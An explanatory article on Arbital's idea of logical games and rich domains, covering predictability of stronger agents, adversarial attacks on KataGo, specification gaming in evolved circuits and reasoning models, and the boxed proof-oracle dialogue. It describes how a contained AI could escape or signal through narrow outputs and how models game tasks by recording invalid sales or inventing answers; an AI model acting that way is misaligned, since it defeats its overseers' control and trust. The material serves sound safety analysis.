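# Arbital's "logical game" and the contrast with rich real-world domains

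## What a logical game is and what makes a domain rich

In AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, a logical game is a game imagined to consist only of its mathematical rules. A player of logical chess can only make legal moves. Chess between two people at a table is a rich domain, because one player can also bribe the other or shift a piece unseen. A rich domain has more good strategies than anyone can search and few firm limits on what could happen. The difference affects how much people can know in advance about the behaviour of an agent more intelligent than they are.

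The terms "logical game" and "rich domain" come from Arbital, a wiki that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), conceived as a successor to Wikipedia. According to his co-founder's *Arbital postmortem*, the two began work in January 2015 and opened a private version to MIRI at the end of that year. The project ended in 2017. By then Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words for it, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team's February 2025 announcement that it had moved the public pages to its discussion forum. The page on logical games is two paragraphs long and uses the words "Cartesian" and "rich domain" without explaining them, so its meaning depends on neighbouring pages, some of which are still partly working notes.

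### A universe the size of a chess board

Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, asks the reader to imagine that the whole universe has shrunk to a chess board and two players, and that the rules of chess are its laws of physics. At an ordinary table, moving a rook diagonally breaks a rule, and any hand can do it. In logical chess the move cannot happen, any more than a thrown ball can outrun light. Nobody has to enforce the rules. (Logicians use "logical game" for something else: in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* it is a two-player contest, often infinitely long, that helps to define notions such as truth and proof.)

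A mind that plays chess normally runs on a brain or a computer, and neither fits into a universe of 64 squares. Yudkowsky therefore makes the players "Cartesian", a word that recalls Descartes' division of mind from matter. *Cartesian agent* defines such an agent as a system separate from its environment. The usual formal version has two Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. The environment machine computes what the agent senses. The agent machine takes that as input and computes an action, which the environment machine uses to compute what the agent senses next. In logical chess, the player receives the position and returns a legal move.

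Yudkowsky explains in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* that an event inside a Cartesian universe can change what the agent senses but cannot kill the agent or alter its thinking. But a psychedelic mushroom changes how a real person thinks as well as what they see, and someone who drops an anvil on their own head receives more than a pain signal. The idealisation is still common. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents that stand outside their environment "dualistic" and finds the same assumption throughout the leading theories of rational agency. One of its examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI can do reasonably well in any environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself.

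Real-world chess has none of these protections. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists a dozen things a player might do to win, and each part of the definition of logical chess removes some of them:

- Because the rules are unbreakable, a player cannot switch pieces while the opponent looks away.
- Because the players are Cartesian, neither can annoy, drug or shoot the other, or cause a lapse of memory.
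- Because the universe contains only the board and the players, there is no candy to offer as a bribe, no future game to promise to lose, no referee to pay, and no camera to sabotage so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

The list also includes a much longer route to victory, in which a player forces badly designed circuits to work as a radio, gets onto the Internet, builds a smarter agent there, and has that agent rearrange the universe until it looks as if the player won. Or the player could achieve whatever the victory was supposed to achieve in an entirely different way.

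A move chosen because it is likely to fool this particular opponent is harder to classify. The move is legal, and logical chess permits it, but the two games differ in where the player's knowledge of the opponent could come from. At a real table, the player can watch the opponent's face, consider their reputation, and use what psychologists have learned about human error. In logical chess, once play has begun, the player can learn about the opponent only from their moves. The legality of moves therefore doesn't fully separate the two games, because a player who never breaks a rule may still be drawing on the wider world.

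### Two conditions for richness

Arbital defines a rich domain by two conditions. First, the space of strategies is too large and irregular for human intelligence to find all the best ones. Second, people cannot easily use the domain's known workings to rule out some event or show that some goal is out of reach. By this definition, richness is a matter of degree and depends on who is searching.

Logical tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, allow 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and only 5,478 of those can arise in play. A computer can check them all almost instantly, and perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Superior intelligence doesn't help against a human who knows the basic strategies, because even a perfect player can only draw, as Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability*.

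Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and Claude Shannon estimated that about 10¹²⁰ games are possible. Go is larger. Each of the 361 points on a full-sized board is empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². About one in a hundred of these is legal, leaving about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions, and nobody has solved the full-sized game.

Chess was still unsolved in September 2026, when Elon Musk predicted that it "will be fully solved one day" because so few chess moves are not stupid. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, grants that only a few of the legal moves in a position deserve serious thought, and that chess programs depend on discarding the others quickly. But he points out that "solved" has a stricter meaning in game theory, which requires proving what the result is when both sides play perfectly from the initial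 position. Such a proof has to deal with every legal reply, including the ones that look stupid, unless it shows rigorously that a reply can be ignored.

People have solved only the end of the game. Databases now give the correct result for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and work on eight is under way. The sixth game of the 2021 world championship shows that richness can depend on the observer. When Ian Nepomniachtchi captured a pawn on move 115, seven pieces remained, and from then on spectators with access to a database could see at once that the position was a draw. The players had no such help. Nepomniachtchi later made a losing move, and Magnus Carlsen won.

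Some limits on a chess game follow from the rules in a few lines of reasoning, and they hold however intelligent the opponent is. A bishop never leaves the colour it starts on. A side can have at most nine queens, the original and one for each of its eight pawns. Play cannot go on for ever, because under the international rules the game is drawn once each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

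The rules do not tell anyone so easily who wins. They do guarantee that the question has an answer. Ernst Zermelo already knew in 1913, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that in a game of finite length one player or the other has a winning strategy, provided that both can see all earlier moves and there are no draws. Chess has draws, but a small trick deals with them:

1. Count every draw as a win for Black. Then either White can force a true win, or Black can force at least a draw.
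2. Count every draw as a win for White. Then either Black can force a true win, or White can force at least a draw.
3. Put the two results together. Either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw.

Most strong players expect the answer to be a draw, but no one has proved it.

Arbital ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical Go because a player's options are no longer limited to the nine squares. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio, escapes onto the Internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human opponent in the face. The board has the same 5,478 positions as in the logical game, but nobody knows how many ways there are to affect the opponent, and the rules of tic-tac-toe don't limit them.

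### Is logical chess rich?

Yudkowsky states that real-world chess is a rich domain and logical chess is not. This is hard to reconcile with the condition on search, which logical chess meets. It is even harder to reconcile with Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, where a problem is rich if adding computing power keeps improving on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe fails that test because there is nothing left to improve. So does a problem with a single solution where bad guesses give no hint of better ones, such as guessing a long random password. Chess and Go pass, since a program with more time to search generally finds better moves.

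Separating the two conditions reduces the conflict. The arrangement below uses only the two questions that Arbital's definition raises, though Arbital does not arrange them this way.

| Domain | Can people search all the good strategies? | Do the known rules easily limit what can happen? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical tic-tac-toe | Yes | Yes | Narrow |
| Logical chess and logical Go | No | Yes for the kinds of event that can occur; no for who wins with perfect play | In between |
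| Real-world tic-tac-toe | Only on the board | No | Rich |
| Real-world chess | No | No | Rich |

Arbital's definition joins its conditions with "and", so a domain that meets only one of them is not fully rich. On that reading, Yudkowsky's sentence is defensible. A strong program can win logical chess in a way no human foresaw, and by Vinge's Principle a weaker player cannot predict its exact moves, but the win will still be a legal checkmate. But the sentence is too blunt, because the condition on limits covers goals as well as events, and nobody can yet tell from the rules whether White can force a win. Yudkowsky seems to allow for this, since he picks logical tic-tac-toe rather than logical chess as his example of a "definitely, indisputably" narrow domain. It is safest to treat logical chess as a mixed case, with open-ended strategies but a closed set of possible events.

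### Why almost every real domain counts as rich

Arbital claims that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or could be for all anyone knows, because most things in the real world are entangled with many other things. The weaker claim, that a domain could be rich, is much easier to defend. It requires only that nobody has a complete list of the ways the domain's parts affect each other and the outside world, whereas showing that a domain is rich requires finding strategies beyond the obvious ones. The definition of logical tic-tac-toe supplies that list, but for a game with a real board, computer and opponent, someone has to compile it and could miss something.

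Yudkowsky's example of entanglement is that a pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational influence on the Moon. By Newton's law, a 100-gram pebble accelerates the Moon by only about 4.5 × 10⁻²⁹ metres per second squared, and throwing the pebble changes that figure only slightly. The obvious reply, conceded in a note in Arbital, is that the effect does not seem usefully controllable, since an AI could not isolate any part of it to steer. An interaction does not add to anyone's options if nobody can control it.

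This makes the idea that everything interacts with everything much less important. Universal interaction explains why no real domain is indisputably narrow, but it does not make a domain rich. Some of the interactions must be ones that an agent could predict and use, and that people have overlooked or cannot rule out. Bribery and distraction easily meet this condition, but well-understood physics shows why the pebble does not. In the disputed cases between these, people doubt that an effect is usable but have no calculation to support the doubt.

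Because "almost all" and "could be" are vague, Arbital adds a working version of the claim. Any superintelligence (an AI that outperforms every human on every cognitive problem) with options beyond those of a very restricted theorem-proving system should be given at least a one-third probability of being cognitively uncontainable, meaning that people cannot hold all its strategies in mind. One surviving copy of the page prints the figure as "13" where other copies have 1/3, evidently because the fraction bar dropped out.

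The working version is more precise than the slogan, but also weaker. It is about agents rather than domains, and one third is much less than "almost all", so someone could accept it and still think that most superintelligences would be containable. Arbital doesn't derive the number. The working version is most useful as a rule of caution that requires a designer who believes an AI's options are narrow to show that they are.

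## Predicting a stronger player when the rules are fully known

Both players in logical chess know every rule and see every piece, yet the weaker one often cannot tell what the stronger one will do next. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises this: in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. The argument runs as follows:

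1. Suppose you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position.
2. Whenever it was your turn, you could work out what Deep Blue would do and play that move.
3. You would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. You do not play that well.
5. So there are positions in which you cannot predict Deep Blue's move.

It follows only that some predictions fail. A player might foresee nine moves in ten and lose because of the tenth. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence as a proof by contradiction. He argues that nobody can predict such a system's actions "precisely and consistently", but grants that forecasts can still do better than chance.

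The second step works because anyone who can name a legal move in logical chess can make it, and both players choose from the same information. By contrast, someone who could predict every stride of a champion sprinter would still lose the race. Yampolskiy's proof assumes that anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions can also make them. The argument is therefore more reliable in a logical game than in the real world, where the stronger agent may also have information or physical abilities that the predictor lacks.

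The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to follow up his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author who could think of everything a smarter character would think of would be just as smart. Vinge drew a much wider conclusion, that the world would be beyond human understanding once minds smarter than ours arrived. In 1993 he wrote of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

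Arbital accepts that authors can't work out exactly what a character smarter than themselves would do, but rejects the conclusion that nothing about a smarter agent can be predicted. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves, but they knew how it chose them, so they could expect it to win.

### Less sure of the move, surer of the result

Vingean uncertainty is this combination of doubt about an agent's next action and confidence about where its actions will lead. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares it to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict each turn but is confident of arriving. Yudkowsky then imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a weak player and can only guess at the best move, so he would make the same guess for either man. His belief that Kasparov is better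 affects only his prediction of the result.

Some readers objected that this has little to do with intelligence. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will come on. But that uncertainty comes from missing information about the weather and the people in the room. In chess, the observer sees the whole position and is still unsure. Another reader pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole whatever path it takes. The reply was that an observer could work out from the probability of every bounce that the ball would reach the bottom, but could not work out from the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves that he would win.

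Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you assign a probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, your forecast is the same for both players, but you should expect their games to be very different.

Suppose, for illustration, that a game contains 40 positions in which only one move avoids defeat, and each time you assign a 60% probability to Deep Blue playing that move. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random according to your probabilities, finds all 40 with probability 0.6⁴⁰, or about 1 in 750 million. Even with only ten such positions, its chance would be about 1 in 165. If Deep Blue misses a saving move once in a thousand times, it finds all 40 with probability 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%. You were unsure which move would save the game, but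 you had little doubt that Deep Blue would find it. RandomBlue makes mistakes because it treats your uncertainty about the right move as odds for choosing a wrong one.

This gap exists only because you cannot work out everything that follows from the rules. If you could, you would know which move saved the game and give it almost all the probability, and RandomBlue would find it too. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the point in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rules of chess determine a vast structure of possible games, and not even Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, can survey all of it. They describe a stronger player as one who knows more truths about that structure. A surprising move from such a player is evidence that the observer missed one of those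 truths.

A surprising move from RandomBlue is no such evidence. Suppose your opponent plays a move that seems to throw away a rook, and beforehand you gave it one chance in fifty of being the best move available. Assume that Deep Blue always plays this move when it is best, and plays it by mistake once in a thousand times when it is not. After seeing it, you should think it is best with probability

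0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 95%.

If Deep Blue made the move, you are probably in more trouble than you realised. RandomBlue would play it about one time in fifty whether or not it was good, so if RandomBlue made the move, the probability that it is best stays at 2%, and you have probably won a rook. The conclusion about Deep Blue depends on how rarely it blunders. If it made this mistake one time in fifty instead of one in a thousand, the probability that the move is best would drop from 95% to about 50%.

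### Surprise within known limits

Arbital's broader term for this kind of unpredictability is cognitive uncontainability. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain, relative to an observer, when the observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novice playing a powerful chess program. The program is uncontainable on the board because the novice cannot imagine everything it might do there, but it is easily containable in the larger world because the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the board.

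The novice is confident because they know something about the machine, such as that it has no arm and only outputs moves. In logical chess, the rules alone would justify that confidence. The logical game thus shows that being surprised by an agent is different from having no idea what it might do. Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, answered Vinge similarly, saying that even if people could not say what a dominant AI would do, they could rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid.

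### Exceptions and easy moves

A reader on Arbital asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue by working through its computations on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or up to 36 billion in three minutes. A person who checked one position every second, without sleeping, would need more than 1,100 years to predict a single move. That person would also be playing as well as Deep Blue, only very slowly, so the objection doesn't refute the argument. It does show that Vinge's Principle is about agents with limited time and computing power. Arbital allows for this by claiming only that the programmers lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid", which a second copy of the program and a fast enough computer would provide.

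Arbital also makes an exception for simple, closed domains such as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best play. Even there, a human may not be able to predict a perfect player's exact moves, because every opening square leads to a draw with perfect play, so the player could start anywhere. Failing to predict someone's moves therefore does not prove that they are the better player.

Chess also has plenty of moves that anyone can predict, such as recapturing a queen. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who began analysing games after a cheating accusation at the 2006 world championship, measures how often a player's move matches the first choice of an engine, a chess-playing program. He also counts matches with moves that the engine rates as equally good but lists lower. He starts from the principle that a strong player is more likely to find the best move when it is much better than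 any alternative (Regan, 2026, *Chess Research and Public Interests*). His model uses the player's rating and the engine's evaluations to give every legal move a probability, calculated by raising the best move's probability to a power. If the best move has a probability of 60% and the gap in value gives another move an exponent of 3, that move has a probability of 0.6³, or about 22%. With an exponent of 8, its probability would be less than 2%.

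The match rate also measures how often a player can predict the engine's move, if their best guess is the move they would make themselves. But a player with a high match rate can still be much weaker than the engine. At an invented rate of 95%, and treating each move as independent, a player would match the engine on all 40 moves of a game only about 13% of the time. Regan lists the engine Stockfish 16 at a rating of 3,544, against about 2,800 for a human of world championship calibre. By the standard formula, the human would expect to score about 1.4% of the available points. This figure is rough, because engines get their ratings mainly by playing one another, but finding the easy moves clearly does not bring a human close to the engine's strength.

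### When the stronger player loses

Confidence about the result can be misplaced too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the adversaries learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could also query KataGo's neural network to anticipate its replies, which is the kind of machine aid that Vinge's Principle excludes. On the board, they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

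The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked this attack, they trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and leave it open to capture. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo was already superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, even though the adversary itself lost to amateurs. Human experts learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

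KataGo's neglect of the ring was a blunder, though an observer who trusted it as they would trust Deep Blue might have taken it for a deep plan. KataGo rarely blundered against ordinary opponents, but its error rate was very high in positions of this kind, and the adversary had been trained to find positions where KataGo would go wrong. The result also shows that players can't always be ranked on a single scale of strength, since KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Yudkowsky had allowed for something similar in 2015, when he wrote that an AI could be less competent than people and still unpredictable to them if it searched a part of the strategy space that they find difficult.

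KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others:

- **Training on known attack positions.** A newly trained adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games when KataGo made 4,096 "visits", or search steps, per move. At 65,536 visits the rate fell to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI. Another adversary won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the stronger network of May 2024.
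- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo could handle the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and cyclic attacks beat that too.

More search generally helped, but none of the defences stopped newly trained adversaries. These figures are now out of date because contributors gave KataGo stronger networks in March and April 2026.

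In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. In the deciding game, Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favour and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move (信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). He began with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning, and he won by 11.5 points without any fierce fighting in the middle game, so this does not look like another cyclic attack. The win also does not show that he could beat KataGo on even terms. The first game followed the Deep Blue pattern. KataGo made an early move that Shin had not expected, and he lost heavily (천, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, 2026).

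### Understanding the moves afterwards

A player who could not predict a move may still be able to see why it was good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines from its search, and looked for patterns in its neural network that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate "concept" and kept only those they could teach to another network, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped concepts that did not seem new compared with human games.

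Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2,700 and 2,800 and one just below 2,700. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four of the concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Puzzles in total |
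|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but only by one to five correct answers each on tests of 12 or 16 puzzles. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from differences in difficulty. Schut and colleagues also selected the concepts for being teachable, so we can't tell from the results how many of AlphaZero's surprising moves a human could come to understand.

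The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that at least some of the moves made sense to them afterwards. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square that a grandmaster had chosen straight away. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the detour "clever", because advancing the pawn left a weakness that White could attack. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before studying it, and two of four new ones afterwards.

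One grandmaster did not learn another concept, which involved valuing space over material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected the right pawn advance in a later one, because Black could reply with a rook move that seemed to hold on to an extra pawn. AlphaZero continued its line past that reply because it evaluated the rook as badly placed. The idea the grandmaster missed required no facts from outside the game, and anyone could check it by playing through the line on a board.

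## How real systems depart from the rules they are meant to follow

AlphaZero's surprising moves were all legal moves in the game. But a game, or any other task with rules, that is built out of transistors and software also has physical properties and programming mistakes that the rules don't mention. A search for high scores can use these, even if the search involves no intelligence. Researchers saw this with evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a set of designs and keep the ones that score best.

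### A radio that nobody designed

Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use capacitors to time such a circuit, but Layzell gave an evolutionary algorithm only ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches to connect them. He scored each design by running it as a real circuit. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

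Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that these circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the signal stayed steady for the two milliseconds the equipment needed to sample it. The scoring rule was partly responsible, because random arrangements of transistors almost never oscillate and Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to give the algorithm something to build on.

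The genuine oscillators also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in. Layzell's simulations of the evolved oscillators did not oscillate, even though they included all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuits.

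A circuit simulation is close to a logical game, because its rules determine everything that can happen in it. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation therefore could not have produced the radio. The experimenter has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the circuit, and nobody would have thought to include the PCs.

Arbital's list of ways to win at chess includes forcing badly designed circuits to work as a radio, and this experiment gives the idea some support. But Layzell's circuits only received signals. Amplifying a stray signal for two milliseconds is also a long way from sending a message that a computer on the Internet would accept.

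### A legal move that crashed the opponent

Even when everything is in software, the rules in the code may differ from the rules the programmers had in mind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from researchers. In one, physicists used an algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. It put all the atoms at a single point, which their energy model had failed to forbid. After they corrected the model, the next results broke a different physical law.

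In a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most searched through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Versions that chose such squares right away won many games, because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

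The move was legal because no square on an infinite board is out of bounds. In the logical game it would have wasted a turn. But the opponents were programs running in limited memory, which can't hold an infinite board, so a move in the game could stop a player from working at all. A Cartesian player is immune to that by definition. The programs that beat KataGo also made only legal moves, but they won because KataGo replied badly, which could also happen in logical Go.

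The anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues show that the options available in a real system can go well beyond the rulebook, and that finding them doesn't take a superintelligence. The evolved player had no understanding of memory, and the algorithm just kept the versions that won. The collection doesn't show how common such results are, because Lehman and colleagues chose its 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

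### Language models and the letter of the task

Specification gaming means meeting the literal measure of success on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In 2025 Palisade Research demonstrated it in a chess task with reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem before answering. Another researcher demonstrated it in tic-tac-toe. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regard each of these as a single toy setting, and they built eight settings of their own to test how general the behaviour was.

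In one setting, a model short of its sales quota could reach it by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service model could improve its ratings by sending the feedback link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. In a third, a model was asked for a set of answers, but the description of one task was missing, and the model could invent an answer instead of reporting the problem.

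Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date. The comparisons between training methods and instructions are more likely to remain useful:

- **Reasoning training.** In four pairs of open models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the specification more often than the version before it. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170%, or from about 1.3 to 2.7 times the earlier rate. Averaged over the coding settings the rate roughly quadrupled, while in the others it rose by 43%.
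- **Reasoning effort.** All six models with adjustable effort had a higher rate at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced the rate.
- **Instructions.** Telling models not to use the specific exploit reduced the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting it fell almost to zero. In the two settings where models wrote code to pass tests, one of which was wrong, it fell much less.

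Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that their instructions named the exploit, which real users often couldn't do because they wouldn't know all the possible exploits. A rule against a particular trick helps only if someone has thought of the trick, and the difficulty of thinking of every trick is also what makes a domain rich.

But specification gaming doesn't require a rich domain. Two of the eight settings were multiple-choice questions, where the model could only pick one of the printed answers. In one of these, the model learned that a particular wrong answer would score well, and this setting had one of the highest average rates of gaming. Limiting a system to a few known options therefore doesn't remove the need to specify the goal correctly.

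### An oracle with one bit of output

In the dialogue from Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice tries to build a narrow domain for an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways around her restrictions. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link, and he replies that the currents in its transistors also affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. He says it could manipulate the people who read its answers, and could learn a lot about them from its own code. She then limits its answers to a few bits and controls when they arrive, so that the timing can't carry a message.

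Alice suggests using those few bits to ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob still objects that if the AI's designers got its goals wrong, it could choose the policy more likely to lead to a hostile AI later. He thinks the two AIs could coordinate without any contact.

The number of bits limits how much the AI can say, but not how much depends on the answer. Its output looks as narrow as a move in tic-tac-toe, but it affects the real world. With one bit, the AI can choose between two policies, and people who could check the answer would not have needed to ask. Over ten such questions, it chooses among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of policies.

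Alice's last design removes the policy question. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics. A proof checker outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this complete system "might actually work", a weaker claim than saying it is safe.

The design is better than the policy oracle because the AI cannot produce a 1 unless a valid proof exists. It can still produce a 0 by withholding a proof, and a reader warns in a comment on the Arbital page that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can cause trouble. Suppose people ask about ten theorems that the AI can prove. By choosing which to prove, it can send any of 1,024 patterns of 1s and 0s. Every 1 would be correct, but people who acted on the 0s could be misled. The safety of the oracle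 therefore depends partly on what people do when it gives no proof.

Bob accepts the design but calls it useless. He wants an AI that could protect the world from other dangerous AIs, and he does not see how knowing that a theorem is provable would do that. Alice replies that the AI could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob says that such a box would have sped up research at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, by perhaps a week or a month over its whole history, because most of the work is thinking up the theorems. When Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems as well, he objects that this would again give it a rich output channel, through which it could influence how people design future AIs.

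### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Alice's sample question was whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in ZF. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he made with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines for Lean, a programming language and proof checker. There is no paper for humans to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

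A day later, the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and proof were correct. Mathematicians could therefore rely on the result before any of them understood the argument, as Alice had imagined.

In other respects the arrangement was quite unlike Alice's oracle. Claude worked with an expert for months and produced 17 million lines of public code. Opening a Lean file is also riskier than reading a proof on paper, because Lean files can run programs. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at an earlier formal proof, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann proof, the community came closer to Alice's sealed box by running its final checks on an exported list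 of proof steps, which could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

A check in Lean also answers a slightly different question from hers. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that Lean is founded on type theory, not set theory. People can translate between the two, but the known translation of a system like Lean's into set theory adds axioms stating that certain very large infinite sets exist. A theorem checked in Lean could in principle depend on those extra axioms, so the check does not by itself prove that the theorem follows from ZF.

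### How a false proof passed

The oracle's safety depends on the checker never accepting an invalid proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but it passed both Lean's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, and an older version of nanoda, an independent checker.

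In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), attributes the failure to a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. The kernel skipped a check it should have made. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. The false proof got past both checkers. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the Lean developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

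An invalid step cannot happen in a logical game, but in Lean that is true only if the software works. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubted that running a second checker helps much, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had since found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. That is good evidence for using several checkers, although the Collatz case shows that two can fail together.

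By October the Lean developers had gone further with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from sets, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory behind the model is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's own code, but not in the software that turns the code into a running program. A second checker, con-ron, reduces that risk because it uses the same algorithm in another programming language, with a proof that the translation is faithful, and the same bug is unlikely to affect both languages.

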